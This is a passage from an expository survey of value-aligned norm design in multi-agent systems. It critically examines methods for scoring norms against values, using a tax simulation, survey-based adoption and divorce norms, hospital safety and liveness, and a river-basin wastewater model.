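|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of religion | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.22 |
| Weight of permissiveness | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Adoption, scored by religion | 0.44 | −0.64 | −0.09 |
| Adoption, scored by permissiveness | 0.61 | −0.58 | 0.12 |
| Divorce, scored by religion | 0.56 | −0.33 | 0.01 |
| Divorce, scored by permissiveness | 0.76 | −0.18 | 0.32 |
| **Total for permitting adoption** | 0.56 | −0.62 | 0.07 |
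| **Total for permitting divorce** | 0.70 | −0.29 | 0.25 |

Each prohibition has the opposite total, so the method permits both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and prohibits both in Albania. Serramia and colleagues conclude that a ranking of values alone is not enough. Swedes and Czechs both rank permissiveness first, but they differ sharply over what religion implies for adoption.

The method multiplies each group's average answer by that group's share of the respondents and adds the two products. The result is the average answer of all respondents, apart from small differences due to skipped questions. Dividing people by car ownership would have produced the same totals. The method therefore permitted an action wherever average opinion favoured it, and the two values had no effect on the outcome.

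It is also doubtful that the scores describe the values at all. In Albania, adoption and divorce both have negative scores under permissiveness, which is odd for a value meant to favour personal freedom. The figures make more sense as the opinions of less religious Albanians. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that a full defence of its assumptions is beyond the paper's scope. The study shows that the calculation can be run on survey data but does not test whether the method finds norms that promote a society's values.

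### Readable reasons, disputed scores

The approach makes the reasons for a norm easy to inspect. A resident who dislikes the litter rule can trace it to a few numbers and challenge any of them. The policymaker can also compare norms before the system exists, without running a simulation.

Norms about conduct are also easier to monitor than norms about results, as Sileno and Zurek argue. An observer can check conduct while it happens, but outcomes may be delayed, uncertain or hard to attribute to anyone. A roadside camera can immediately detect a short gap between two vans, but finding out whether the gap caused a crash takes an investigation.

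However, somebody has to supply the scores, and small changes in them can alter the result. If cleaning up litter in one's way scored 0.5 for civility instead of 0.8, the winning norm's total would fall from 0.3 to 0. Few people could confidently say which figure is right. Serramia and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to quantify how good a norm is for a value, and that their method takes the society's value system as given.

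Newer work has not removed this dependence on the designer. In *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether agents follow ranked moral norms, the designer specifies how to measure adherence to each norm and how much force it has. Other researchers are trying to learn such judgements from people's preferences, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

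### When the effect depends on other agents

A harder problem is that the same action can help or harm a value depending on what other agents do. Bench-Capon and Modgil give the example of a British driver who finds a stationary obstacle in the left-hand lane while another car approaches. If the driver pulls out into the right-hand lane, the effect depends on the oncoming driver:

| Oncoming driver's action | Values demoted |
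|---|---|
| Continues or slows down | Progress and safety of both drivers, who collide head-on |
| Stops | Oncoming driver's progress |
| Changes lane | Oncoming driver's progress and safety |
| Mounts the pavement | Possibly pedestrians' safety |

A transition system can represent these differences because its labels apply to joint actions, but the number of joint actions grows very quickly as agents are added. The two drivers in the example have five options each, which makes 25 combinations. Ten such drivers would have almost ten million. Serramia and colleagues avoid this growth by scoring each action separately, but their functions then cannot account for the other driver's response.

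The method partly addresses this problem because every action in it comes with a condition. A designer can treat "pull out when a car is approaching" and "pull out when the road is clear" as different actions with different scores. The road authority could give close following a low safety score in general and a higher one when a radio link makes both vans brake together.

The scores can also take likely consequences into account. Kicking litter scores badly for civility partly because it may hurt somebody, even if a particular kick hurts nobody. Sileno and Zurek note more generally that when people broadly agree on an action's foreseeable consequences, they can use them to write norms about conduct. For example, drivers know without a simulation that pulling out in front of an oncoming car is dangerous.

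This reply works well for familiar actions with local effects, but less well when the effect comes from many agents together. In the earlier motorway example, a shorter gap saved fuel on every trip but made deliveries so much cheaper that total fuel use rose. A designer who scored close following one van at a time would give it a positive score for sustainability. Adding a condition about the van in front would not help, because the extra fuel is used on trips that would not otherwise have happened. The designer could lower the score to account for these extra trips, but would first need to predict how much traffic the norm would create. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) instead defines a norm's alignment by whether it leads to better states of the world, which makes that prediction part of the calculation.

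## Norms judged by the outcomes they produce

A designer who cannot work out how people will respond to a norm can simulate a society under that norm and score the result. The designer does not have to score each action, but needs a model of the society's behavior and a function that scores the states the society can reach.

### Values as preferences between states

*Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021) supplied the formal model. It describes the world as a transition system, the map of situations and moves introduced earlier, and treats a value as a preference between two situations, or states. For a given agent and value, the preference Prf(s, s′) runs from −1 to 1. It is positive if the agent considers state s′ better than state s by that value, and negative if worse. Each agent has its own preferences, so two people who both value equality can still rank the same states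 differently.

A norm changes where the moves lead. On payday, a worker's money normally rises from x to x + salary. Under a 20% income tax, the same move leads to x + 0.8 × salary. To find out how well a norm serves a value, Sierra and colleagues follow every path, or sequence of moves, that the norm makes possible, and average the preferences along the way:

alignment = (sum of Prf over all moves on all paths) / (total number of moves)

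Most systems have too many paths to list, so in practice a program samples some at random and cuts each one off at a fixed length.

They tried the formula on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They compared three norms: no tax, a tax that rises steeply with a player's gain, and a flat tax of one third. The players' gains after tax are:

| Choices | No tax | Rising tax | Flat tax |
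|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| One defects, one cooperates | 9 and 0 | 4 and 0 | 6 and 0 |
| Both defect | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |

The program sampled 20,000 games of ten rounds, in which players chose at random from the actions open to them. When equality meant that players had similar total gains, the rising tax was best aligned in every case where one player had only one action available. The flat tax tied with no tax, because it shrinks both players' gains by the same proportion. When both players could choose either action, their gains evened out and the three norms tied. An agent that looked only at its own gain never ranked either tax above no tax.

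The advantage of the rising tax depends on the players choosing their moves at random. Under all three norms, a player gains more by defecting, whatever the other player does. Two self-interested players would therefore both defect every time and end up equal, with or without a tax.

Averaging changes also gives a norm no credit for keeping a system safe. *Measuring Value Alignment* applies the same formula to a car that can be in a safe state, an unsafe state or an accident. The norm "drive fast when safe" scores about −0.22 for safety, and "always drive slow" scores 0. The ranking is sensible, but slow driving scores 0 because the car's state never changes, so a car that stayed in the unsafe state throughout would score the same.

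### Scoring the final state

Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, replaced the average over moves with a score for the state in which the society ends up. They also stopped building the score from individual agents' preferences, and took the viewpoint of a policymaker who can see the whole society and has targets for it. In the 2022 version, their definition is

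Algn(N, v) = E[ f_v( out(P_N) ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- N is the norm system, with every number in it filled in, such as the tax rate and the size of the fine.
- v is the value.
- P_N is a path that the society might take under those norms. It is random, because chance affects what happens.
- out(P_N) is the last state on that path.
- f_v is the function that grounds the value by scoring a state from −1 to 1.
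- E is the expected value, which a program estimates by running the simulation many times and averaging the scores.

An alignment of 1 means the society always ends in a state that fully promotes the value, and −1 means it always ends in a state that strongly opposes the value. A society that starts safe and stays safe now gets a high score instead of 0.

### A simulated tax system

The definition lets a computer search for good norms as well as judge existing ones. Montes and Sierra demonstrate this on the society of 200 taxpayers mentioned earlier, ten of whom are evaders. Each agent starts with a random wealth between 0 and 100. At every step the program ranks the agents by wealth and divides them into fifths of 40 agents each. It then collects taxes, adds 5% to the common fund as a return on investment, and pays the whole fund out again. Four norms control the process:

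| Norm | What it sets | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Tax rate for each fifth | 0–100% |
| Redistribution | Share of the fund paid to each fifth | 0–100%, adding up to 100% |
| Detection | Chance of catching an evader at each step | 0–50% |
| Fine | What a caught evader pays on top of the tax | 0–100% |

A caught evader never pays more than its total wealth. Evaders receive their share of the fund like everyone else.

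The norms contain twelve numbers, and Montes and Sierra search for good ones with a genetic algorithm, a method that imitates breeding. The algorithm starts with 100 random norm systems and measures each system's alignment by running 500 simulations of ten steps. To choose a parent, it picks two systems at random and keeps the one with the higher alignment. It blends the numbers of two parents to produce offspring, carries the five best systems over unchanged, and repeats the process with the new generation. A search can last up to 500 generations, which could mean simulating 25 million societies.

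Equality and fairness have the scores given earlier: equality falls as the Gini index rises, and fairness rises with the share of evaders in the poorest fifth. For the two values together, the program multiplies the scores, and makes the result negative if both scores are negative. The search found these norms:

| | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest fifth | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% | 2, 79, 56, 65, 59% |
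| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest fifth | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% | 2, 28, 25, 35, 10% |
| Chance of detection | 44% | 45% | 31% |
| Fine | 61% | 56% | 77% |
| Alignment with no norms in force | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.22 |
| **Alignment under these norms** | **0.95** | **0.93** | **0.66** |

An alignment of 0.95 for equality corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.025, so the agents end up with almost the same wealth. For fairness, 0.93 means that on average more than 96% of the evaders finish in the poorest fifth. The 0.66 for both values together understates how well each is served because it is the product of two scores, and even two scores of 0.8 would give only 0.64. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (Riad, de Carvalho and Golpayegani, 2023) also uses an evolutionary search to serve several values at once.

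Montes and Sierra call these norms optimal, but the algorithm stops as soon as it finds a system with an alignment above 0.9. The results for equality and fairness are therefore good but not necessarily the best, and little can be concluded from details such as the higher tax rate for the fourth fifth than for the richest.

### How the norms work

The table below shows how differently the two sets of norms act. It applies the published rates once to the average wealth of each fifth, leaving out evasion.

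| Fifth | Start | After one step, equality norms | After one step, fairness norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest | 10 | 23 | 13 |
| Second | 30 | 38 | 54 |
| Middle | 50 | 51 | 92 |
| Fourth | 70 | 65 | 54 |
| Richest | 90 | 76 | 44 |

The equality norms narrow the wealth gaps between agents without changing their ranking. The fairness norms change the ranking, but the poorest agents stay almost where they were.

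Montes and Sierra suggest that the fairness norms work by taking money from the upper groups, where undetected evaders gather, and giving it to the middle, where most agents are honest. But undetected evaders pay no tax, so a high tax rate can hurt only the evaders who get caught. In the richest fifth, the 66% tax and the fine together exceed a caught evader's wealth, so the evader loses everything, gets back about 13 from the fund, and drops to the bottom group. Agents there pay 1% in tax and share 2% of the fund, so hardly anyone climbs out. With a 45% chance of detection at each step, an evader has about a 0.3% chance of escaping it for all ten.

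### Crediting individual norms

A high alignment for the whole system does not reveal which norms matter. Montes and Sierra measure this with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing the proceeds of teamwork. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with social values. To calculate it, the program adds the norms one at a time and records how much each one raises the alignment when it joins. The increase depends on which norms are already in force, so the program averages it over all possible orders, of which there are 24 for four norms:

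Shapley value of a norm = average of (alignment after adding it − alignment before adding it)

Leaving a norm out means setting its numbers to a baseline. Here the baseline is no tax, equal shares of the fund for each fifth, no detection and no fine. The results are:

| Norm | Equality | Fairness | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Redistribution | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.27 |
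| Detection | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Fine | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.31 |

The values in each column should add up to the improvement over the baseline. For equality, they add up to 0.61, the difference between 0.95 and 0.34. For both together, the printed values add up to 0.83, but the improvement is 0.88, so at least one of those figures is slightly wrong.

On the group averages in the previous table, the Gini index falls mainly when the fund pays out the taxes. Collecting them lowers the index only from 0.32 to 0.31, because every group loses a similar proportion of its wealth. Paying out the fund then lowers it to 0.21. Montes and Sierra conclude instead that the index falls mainly when the taxes are collected, since roughly equal payments raise everyone's wealth without narrowing the gaps. This explanation is wrong because the Gini index measures gaps relative to average wealth, so an equal payment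 to everyone lowers it.

Redistribution gets so little credit because of the baseline that replaces it. When the program removes the redistribution norm, the fund still pays everyone an equal share, which has almost the same effect as the norm. Montes and Sierra require only that the baseline leave the society unchanged. With no taxes the fund is empty, so any way of dividing it would meet that condition. If the baseline gave the whole fund to the richest fifth, redistribution would get much of the credit for equality. A designer who reads the table without knowing the baseline could wrongly conclude that it hardly matters who gets the money.

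The zero for collection in the last column also needs careful interpretation, because in some norm systems adding a norm can raise alignment in one combination of norms and lower it in another. Montes and Sierra found such reversals in two of their three systems, the exception being the one for equality. In the other two, a Shapley value of zero may therefore be an average of benefits and harms.

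### When a good score hides a bad outcome

Montes and Sierra report that under the fairness norms many law-abiding agents become poorer, and most of them end up in the lower half of the wealth range. The fairness score counts only evaders, so the algorithm does not take losses to other agents into account. Under the equality norms, some evaders finish much richer than the average honest taxpayer, which Montes and Sierra say goes against any normal sense of a fair tax system. Simulation revealed both problems because the researchers could look at the final distribution of wealth as well as the score. They also measured how well the norms for each value served the other.

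Scoring only the final state can hide harm too, and this matters more for safety than for wealth. Suppose the road authority simulates its motorway and scores safety at three moments as 0.9, −0.8 and 0.9, with a pile-up at the second. The final score is 0.9 despite the crash. Montes and Sierra mention averages and minimums as possible alternatives, which here would give 0.33 and −0.8. The authority could also include the number of crashes so far in the description of each state, so that the final state would record the pile-up.

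Averaging over simulations creates a similar problem. A disaster that occurs in one run out of 1,000 has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 500 runs. Even if it did appear, it would barely change the average. In later work, Montes and colleagues note that a designer may want to give very bad outcomes extra weight where they would be especially harmful.

### Agents that respond to the norms

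The taxpayers in the model do not choose whether to evade. Evaders try to evade at every step, however large the fine, and honest agents pay even when the tax rate is 72%. Fines can therefore make evaders poorer but cannot deter them. In a real society, a high chance of detection might persuade most evaders to pay, while very high taxes might lead some honest taxpayers to evade. Montes and Sierra left out such reasoning to keep the example simple, and they expect the best norms to depend on how the agents reason and on the mix of agents in the society.

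Other researchers have included the agents' interests. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for finding norms that rational agents would choose to follow. Norms that work well for the agents spread through a population, and unsuccessful ones die out. The researchers tested the method on simulated traffic, and their aim was to achieve coordination rather than to promote a particular value.

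Montes and colleagues combine strategic choice with values. Their program turns a set of rules into a game and predicts what self-interested players would do. It then weights each outcome by its probability:

alignment = sum over all outcomes z of (probability of z) × f_v(z)

They apply this to two fishers who compete for the best spot, with five values at stake. In the tax model, a designer who wants to add a norm has to run the whole search again, which they call a major limitation. The newer method can add rules to an existing set without repeating the search, but it does not search automatically for the best ones. Its predictions also depend on the players reasoning strategically, which real people often do not do.

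*Interactive Alignment* (2026) instead uses a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, to make the decisions for each of 100 simulated farms that grow barley and hops over 100 rounds. The agents are meant to return some of their output to humans as beer. The study's measure of alignment was 13.9% among simple altruists, 21.6% among altruists who traded only with partners committed to the same goal, and 26.7% among agents that also enforced the norm. But the norm enforcers did not send significantly more beer to humans than the altruists who chose their partners, because their total production was much lower. Whether enforcement looks worthwhile therefore depends on whether the designer scores the alignment rate or the amount of beer.

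Such simulations take a lot of computation. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) recommends using simple models to find out which design choices matter and saving language-model agents for the cases that look risky. A search that needs millions of runs, like the one for the tax norms, would have to use simple models.

### Real policies in a simulated Barcelona

Researchers have also applied outcome-based judgement to real policies. *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?* (Aguilera, Montes and colleagues, 2024) simulates 100 residents of four districts of Barcelona, with ages, incomes and rents drawn from city data. The residents act on needs such as food, shelter and company, but they obey every rule. Charities that work with homeless people helped the researchers classify six policies. Three counted as discriminating against the poor: fines for minor crimes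 or sleeping on the street, prison for those who cannot pay them, and eviction of bankrupt tenants. The other three were unemployment benefit, a minimum income and housing for the homeless.

The researchers ran ten four-month simulations of each of the 64 policy combinations and measured wealth inequality with the Gini index. The three supportive policies together lowered the index by 18.8%, the largest reduction of any combination. The three discriminatory policies raised it by 20.8%.

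On its own, the minimum income raised the index by about 3.5%, although the charities had helped classify it as non-discriminatory. The share of residents who ended up with no money also rose, from 23.8% to 26.6%, even though the policy gives money only to people who have none. With 1,000 simulated residents per policy, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The classification and the simulation also measure different things, since a policy can treat poor people with respect without making wealth more equal. The minimum income was nevertheless part of the best combination of policies, so a judgement about one norm may not hold once other norms are in force.

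### Judging the same norm both ways

Montes and Sierra call their approach consequentialist because they judge norms by their effects. They describe the earlier work of Serramia and colleagues as implicitly deontological, meaning that it takes the link between a norm and a value as given, regardless of the norm's effects. The two approaches can lead to different evaluations of the same norm.

The redistribution rule from the fairness norms gives 42% of the fund to the middle fifth and 2% to the poorest. A policymaker who judges the action would probably call it unfair, because honest people in the poorest fifth get almost nothing. Suppose the policymaker rates paying out the fund this way at −0.6 for fairness, and not doing so at 0.6. By the formula of Serramia and colleagues, obliging the authorities to pay it out this way then has an alignment of −0.6. In the simulation, the same rule has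 a Shapley value of +0.45 for fairness. The numbers are on different scales, but their signs conflict. The judgement of the action is more convincing here, because it includes the honest poor, whom the simulation's measure of fairness leaves out.

The motorway example shows the opposite. A designer who scores close following for each van separately will favour the shorter gap, even though total fuel use rises from 10,000 to 10,800 litres a day in the earlier figures. If the road authority instead scores the outcome as 1 − (daily fuel use / 10,000 litres), the score falls from 0 to −0.08, so the shorter gap demotes sustainability.

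But the simulation gets this right only if it models customers ordering more when deliveries become cheaper. If the modeller assumes that the vans will drive the same distance as before, fuel use falls to 9,000 litres and the score becomes +0.10. The modeller has then made the same mistake as the designer who scored the action, but it is harder to spot, because a resident can question a single score more easily than an assumption inside a traffic model. When the two methods give opposite signs, the authority has good reason to check what each has left out before adopting the norm.

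## What counts as a conflict between values

Values conflict when no available option is best for all of them. Even a designer who knows exactly how each norm affects each value may find that the best norm for one value is not the best for another. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, gives the example of a car that has to be both safe and sustainable. A lighter car uses less energy over the same distance, but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Sifakis mentions a simpler case, a self-driving car whose safest route is also its slowest.

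People also speak of conflict when two rules are incompatible, two people want different things, or somebody objects to a rule. These can all happen without a value conflict, and they call for different remedies.

### Norms that an agent cannot obey together

A norm conflict occurs when an agent cannot comply with all the norms that apply to it. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, define the basic case as two obligations that cannot both be met. A prohibition counts here as an obligation to avoid something. Suppose one norm obliges the delivery vans to make way for ambulances, and another forbids following distances below the minimum. On a crowded motorway, a van may be able to make way only by closing up on the van in front. It would then have to break one of the two norms.

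Sileno and Zurek, who model norms as constraints and values as objectives, define a norm conflict by the actions that remain open to the agent. Let A₁(s) be the set of actions that one source of norms accepts in situation s, and A₂(s) the set that another source accepts. The norms conflict if no action belongs to both sets:

A₁(s) ∩ A₂(s) = ∅

The gap rule allows the van only to stay back, and the ambulance rule allows it only to close up, so no action is acceptable under both. Doing nothing does not avoid the conflict, because Sileno and Zurek count inaction as a choice too.

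A value conflict, by contrast, can leave the agent with many acceptable actions. If the law requires a gap of at least 30 metres, a van can legally keep 60 metres, which is safer, or 30 metres, which burns less fuel. It can reject any option that is worse than another for both values. To choose among the rest, it needs a rule, which Sileno and Zurek call an aggregation function, for combining the safety and fuel scores.

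The choice between 30 and 60 metres is therefore a value conflict without a norm conflict. The ambulance case can be the reverse, because both norms exist to protect people and, if the traffic is crawling, closing up is clearly the safest option.

Norm conflicts and value conflicts also differ in their logic. In standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, a single norm conflict implies that everything is obligatory. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore need a way to stop one conflict from invalidating the rest of an agent's reasoning. A value conflict involves no contradiction, because one gap can be best for safety while another is best for sustainability.

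Their solution lets an agent suspend a norm for a while, at a cost that depends on the norm's weight. They test it on a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot that must keep the rooms clean (weight 1), avoid damage to itself (weight 200) and prevent injury to people (weight 40,000). In one scenario the robot finds broken glass, which will damage it if it cleans the glass up. At each step there is a 12.5% chance that a person will walk in and get hurt. Leaving the glass for one step has an expected cost of

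1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001

Cleaning it up costs 200, so the robot does that.

The weights are judgements about how much cleanliness, the robot and people matter, so the robot settles a norm conflict using something very like values. In Sileno and Zurek's framework, the agent resolves a norm conflict with overriding rules that it derives from the norms, the values and the situation. One such rule might suspend a norm only if doing so prevents more than a certain amount of harm.

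A designer can also turn a value conflict into a norm conflict by writing both values as strict limits. Suppose the vans use 10 litres per 100 km with a 60-metre gap between them and 9 litres with a 30-metre gap. If one norm required a gap of at least 60 metres and another capped fuel use at 9 litres, no gap would satisfy both. If the two values were written as objectives instead, a van could compromise on a gap of 45 metres.

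### People who disagree about values

Van de Poel separates conflicts between two values from conflicts between stakeholders about values. Stakeholders can disagree in at least four ways, shown here with examples from the motorway:

| Subject of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Whether a value is relevant | A company thinks that a rule about gaps should have nothing to do with emissions |
| How important it is | Residents rank safety far above sustainability, and the company ranks them equally |
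| What it means in general | One side takes safety to mean few injuries in total, and the other takes it to mean that nobody faces a high risk |
| What it requires in this setting | Both sides want few injuries, but one thinks this takes 60 metres and the other 40 |

An engineer working alone can face a value conflict, and a group can disagree even when one option is best for every value. The two uHelp communities, for example, disagreed about what a single value, fairness, means.

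The distinction matters because solving one problem may not help with the other. For example, a lighter airbag would ease the conflict between safety and sustainability in a car's design, but it would not persuade a buyer who thinks sustainability is irrelevant to cars.

### Norms that clash with a person's values

Someone may also object to a norm that is compatible with every other norm. Sileno and Zurek distinguish between following a norm (behaving as it requires) and endorsing it (finding it compatible with one's own values). A delivery company that keeps the minimum gap only because of the cameras follows the norm without endorsing it.

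In this test for endorsement, the agent has a minimum acceptable level for each of its values. An obligation is strongly acceptable if the required action reaches the minimum for every value, weakly acceptable if it does so for only some, and strongly unacceptable if it does so for none. For example, a company might score actions from 0 to 10 and want at least 5 for both safety and punctuality. If keeping the gap scores 8 for safety and 3 for punctuality, the obligation is weakly acceptable to the company.

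The middle category is so broad that an obligation failing nine of a person's ten values would still count as weakly acceptable. Sileno and Zurek offer the test as an illustration, and a designer would need finer grades to use it.

A similar scale compares a society's norms with an agent's personal norms, but the result can depend on wording. For example, when the army calls up a pacifist, the law is "weakly unacceptable" if it obliges people to fight and the pacifist's own norm forbids fighting. If a designer instead writes that the law forbids refusing and the pacifist's norm obliges refusing, the same law becomes "strongly unacceptable". A designer could avoid this by treating an obligation to do something as equivalent to a prohibition on every alternative, so that both wordings express the same norms.

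Such conflicts are hard to avoid in public policy. Perello-Moragues, Noriega and colleagues (2019) point out that policymakers design a policy according to their own principles, while the people subject to it act on their own values, interests and motivations.

### Whether values themselves conflict

Schwartz's circle of values places security opposite stimulation, which suggests that some values are opposed by nature. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *Values Never Conflict, Only Practices Do* argues instead that conflict arises only from the practices in which people embed their values. The institute's example is the work of its scientific director, Jeroen van den Hoven, who argues that designers should look for computer systems that respect both privacy and security before sacrificing either.

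Schwartz's own account is closer to this view than the circle suggests. As Montes and Sierra summarise it, values conflict when actions in pursuit of one have consequences that work against another, and consequences depend on circumstances. Montes and Sierra apply the idea to norms and measure how well several values fit together under a given norm system. A set of values is compatible to degree d under norm system N if

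Algn(N, v) ≥ d for every value v in the set

The highest possible d is therefore the alignment of the value that the norms serve worst. The table shows the results for their simulated tax system, where equality means a low Gini index and fairness means that tax evaders end up in the poorest fifth:

| Norms | Equality | Fairness | Highest d |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in force | 0.34 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
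| Optimised for equality | 0.95 | −0.28 | −0.28 |
| Optimised for fairness | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Optimised for the product of the two scores | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Optimised for compatibility | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For the last row, they searched for the norm system with the highest possible d. It has a 45% chance of detection and a fine of 85%, the heaviest fine in any system they found. The agents end up in two groups, one with more than 50 units of wealth and one with less, and all the evaders are in the poorer group. An equality alignment of 0.74 corresponds to an average Gini index of 0.13, and a fairness alignment of 0.74 corresponds to 87% of the evaders finishing in the poorest fifth.

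The degree of compatibility ranges from −0.59 to 0.74 across the rows, even though the values, their definitions and the simulated society are the same in each. A designer could not have predicted this variation from Schwartz's circle, which places both equality and social justice within universalism.

Montes and Sierra conclude that equality and fairness are very incompatible under the norms optimised for equality, although those norms raised fairness by 0.31 from its score of −0.59 with no norms in force. The norms optimised for fairness likewise raised equality from 0.34 to 0.60. A low degree of compatibility means that some value scores poorly under the norms, which can happen even when the norms raised its score. To find out whether the norms raised one value by lowering the other, a designer has to compare the scores with those under no norms.

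Equality and fairness seem to conflict at the top of the range, since none of the searches found norms that score about 0.95 for equality and 0.93 for fairness at once. This is good evidence but not proof, because a genetic algorithm can miss the best solution.

Whether a conflict exists also depends on how the designer grounds the values. In the motorway example, the shorter gap saved fuel per kilometre but increased total fuel use. If sustainability means fuel per kilometre, the shorter gap is more sustainable but less safe, so the two values conflict. If it means total fuel use, the longer gap is better for both.

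Van de Poel's discussion of privacy offers a similar case. If privacy means secrecy, a health app should collect as little personal data as possible, which may make it less useful to doctors. If privacy instead means control over one's data, the app can collect more with its users' consent.

The Delft view is therefore mostly right, but no redesign will help if one value requires a record to be secret and another requires the same record to be public. Even where a better design is possible, it may not exist yet. A radio link that makes vans brake together might one day allow short gaps without extra risk, but the road authority has to set a minimum gap for the vans now on the road.

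### Safety in the computer scientist's sense

Computer scientists also use "safety" for a logical type of requirement. A safety property holds if nothing bad ever happens, and a liveness property holds if something good eventually happens. The designer decides what counts as bad or good. "No stranger ever sees a patient's records" is a safety property. "Every patient eventually gets treatment" is a liveness property, even though patients may die without treatment.

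*KONT* (Kafalı, Ajmeri and Singh, 2017) uses these two properties to compare norm systems for hospitals. Because agents can break norms, nobody can guarantee that nothing bad will happen. *KONT* therefore defines a system as safe if someone is held to account whenever something bad happens. By this definition, a hospital that leaks patients' records is still safe as long as someone is held to account for the leak.

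They compared two norm systems in a simulated hospital. The strict one never lets outside physicians operate, and the relaxed one lets them do so in exceptional situations. The scores are

liveness = procedures the norms support / all 48 procedures

safety = 1 − (procedures by outside physicians / procedures the norms support)

| Situation | Strict: liveness | Strict: safety | Relaxed: liveness | Relaxed: safety |
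|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular practice | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Medical emergency | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Server failure | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.00 |

In regular practice the two systems score the same, so the hospital has nothing to trade off. In an emergency, the strict norms support five procedures and the relaxed norms support 35, about 30 of them by outside physicians. The conflict appears only in some situations, even though the norms and the two properties stay the same.

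The server failure shows how far safety in this study is from safety in the ordinary sense. Physicians cannot log in, so the strict norms support no procedures, yet the hospital still gets a perfect safety score. Most people would call a hospital where nobody can operate dangerous for its patients. In this study, saving a patient's life counts towards liveness, while protecting the patient's privacy counts towards safety.

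The results also fit the theory less well than Kafalı and colleagues say. They write that the relaxed system increases liveness without reducing safety, because outside physicians must still be experts. Yet its safety score in an emergency is 0.14, because the formula counts every procedure by an outsider, even a well-qualified one, as bad. For the same reason, their proposed central registry for checking outsiders' credentials would not raise the safety score, although they expect it to improve both properties. The scores come from generated data about surgical procedures, so they illustrate the calculation but are weak evidence about real hospitals.

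Later work has kept the idea. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) concerns norms that agents develop without a central designer, and one of its tests for such norms is a good balance between liveness and safety.

"Safety" has yet another meaning in Kasenberg and Scheutz's experiment, where the "safety norm" protects the robot from damage and a separate "moral norm" protects people from injury. Before comparing two studies that report a trade-off with safety, a reader should check whose safety is at stake and what counts as harm in each.

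### Sustainability and profit in a river basin

*A norm-aware multi-agent system for social simulations in a river basin*, by Gómez-Sebastià, Oliva-Felipe and colleagues, models a conflict involving sustainability in the Besòs river basin near Barcelona, where households, factories and rain all send water to treatment plants. Factories want to make a profit, and they produce polluted water in the process. Treatment plants want to protect the river as cheaply as possible, so they would prefer to have no factories. A public authority faces the value conflict because it has to protect the river while keeping industry active.

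Without norms, the basin is vulnerable to the tragedy of the commons. A factory that increases production keeps all the profit but shares the harm from its pollution with everyone else. If every factory increases production for this reason, they will overload the plants and ruin the river.

Before a factory can discharge wastewater, it has to negotiate with a plant, which works out how much room it has:

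free capacity = total capacity − household wastewater − rainwater − industrial wastewater already booked

To use invented figures, a plant that can treat 10,000 cubic metres of water a day might receive 6,000 from households and 1,000 from rain, while other factories have booked 2,000. That leaves room for 1,000 more. A factory can then discharge 800 cubic metres without harming the river. If it wants to discharge 1,500, it must store the excess in its own tank, so production conflicts directly with protecting the river only when the tank is full. The plant also charges extra for heavily polluted water, which can kill the bacteria it uses for treatment.

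One of the norms comes from a European directive. From 2006, any plant that serves the equivalent of at least 10,000 people must give wastewater a second stage of treatment before releasing it into the river, or face a sanction. Heavy rain can make this impossible. In the example, if rainwater rises to 5,000 cubic metres, the plant receives 11,000 in total but can treat only 10,000. If it must accept and fully treat all this water, it has no acceptable action, which is a norm conflict in Sileno and Zurek's sense.

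In the model, the authority solves this by suspending the treatment obligation until the rain stops. Plants can then release untreated water without penalty, but a plant that did so before the storm still has to pay. Meanwhile, factories may not discharge anything into the river. The authority thus accepts some pollution that nobody can prevent and limits the total by restricting industry. Gómez-Sebastià and colleagues specify these norms but do not measure profit or water quality under them, so the model does not show how much production would be lost to keep the river cleaner.

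*Using Agent-Based Simulation to understand the role of values in policy-making*, by Perello-Moragues and Noriega, simulates irrigation. *Simulations with Values* models a fishing village whose inhabitants act on Schwartz's values.

A water shortage does not always involve a conflict between values. Holgado-Sánchez, Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation*, simulate a tanker truck that supplies four villages during a drought. The only value is equity, measured as 1 minus the Gini index of water per person. The difficulty is timing, because the most equal distribution after the next delivery may not lead to the most equal distribution on average, so they let the truck fall slightly short of the best next step. Their measure ignores the amount of water, so a population with one litre each scores as well as one with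 100 litres each.

None of these models sets sustainability directly against safety. The road-network experiment by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues comes close, since its drivers weigh sustainability against efficiency and comfort, but it leaves out safety. Van de Poel's car example involves both values, but it comes from engineering design and has no agents or norms. A traffic simulation built for some other purpose may contain the conflict, but research on values and norms seems to offer no experiment that the road authority could use to estimate how much a given saving in fuel would reduce safety.

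## Rules for trading one value against another

After scoring each candidate norm on each value, by judging actions or simulating outcomes, a designer still needs a rule for choosing among the candidates. Different reasonable rules can lead to different choices from the same scores.

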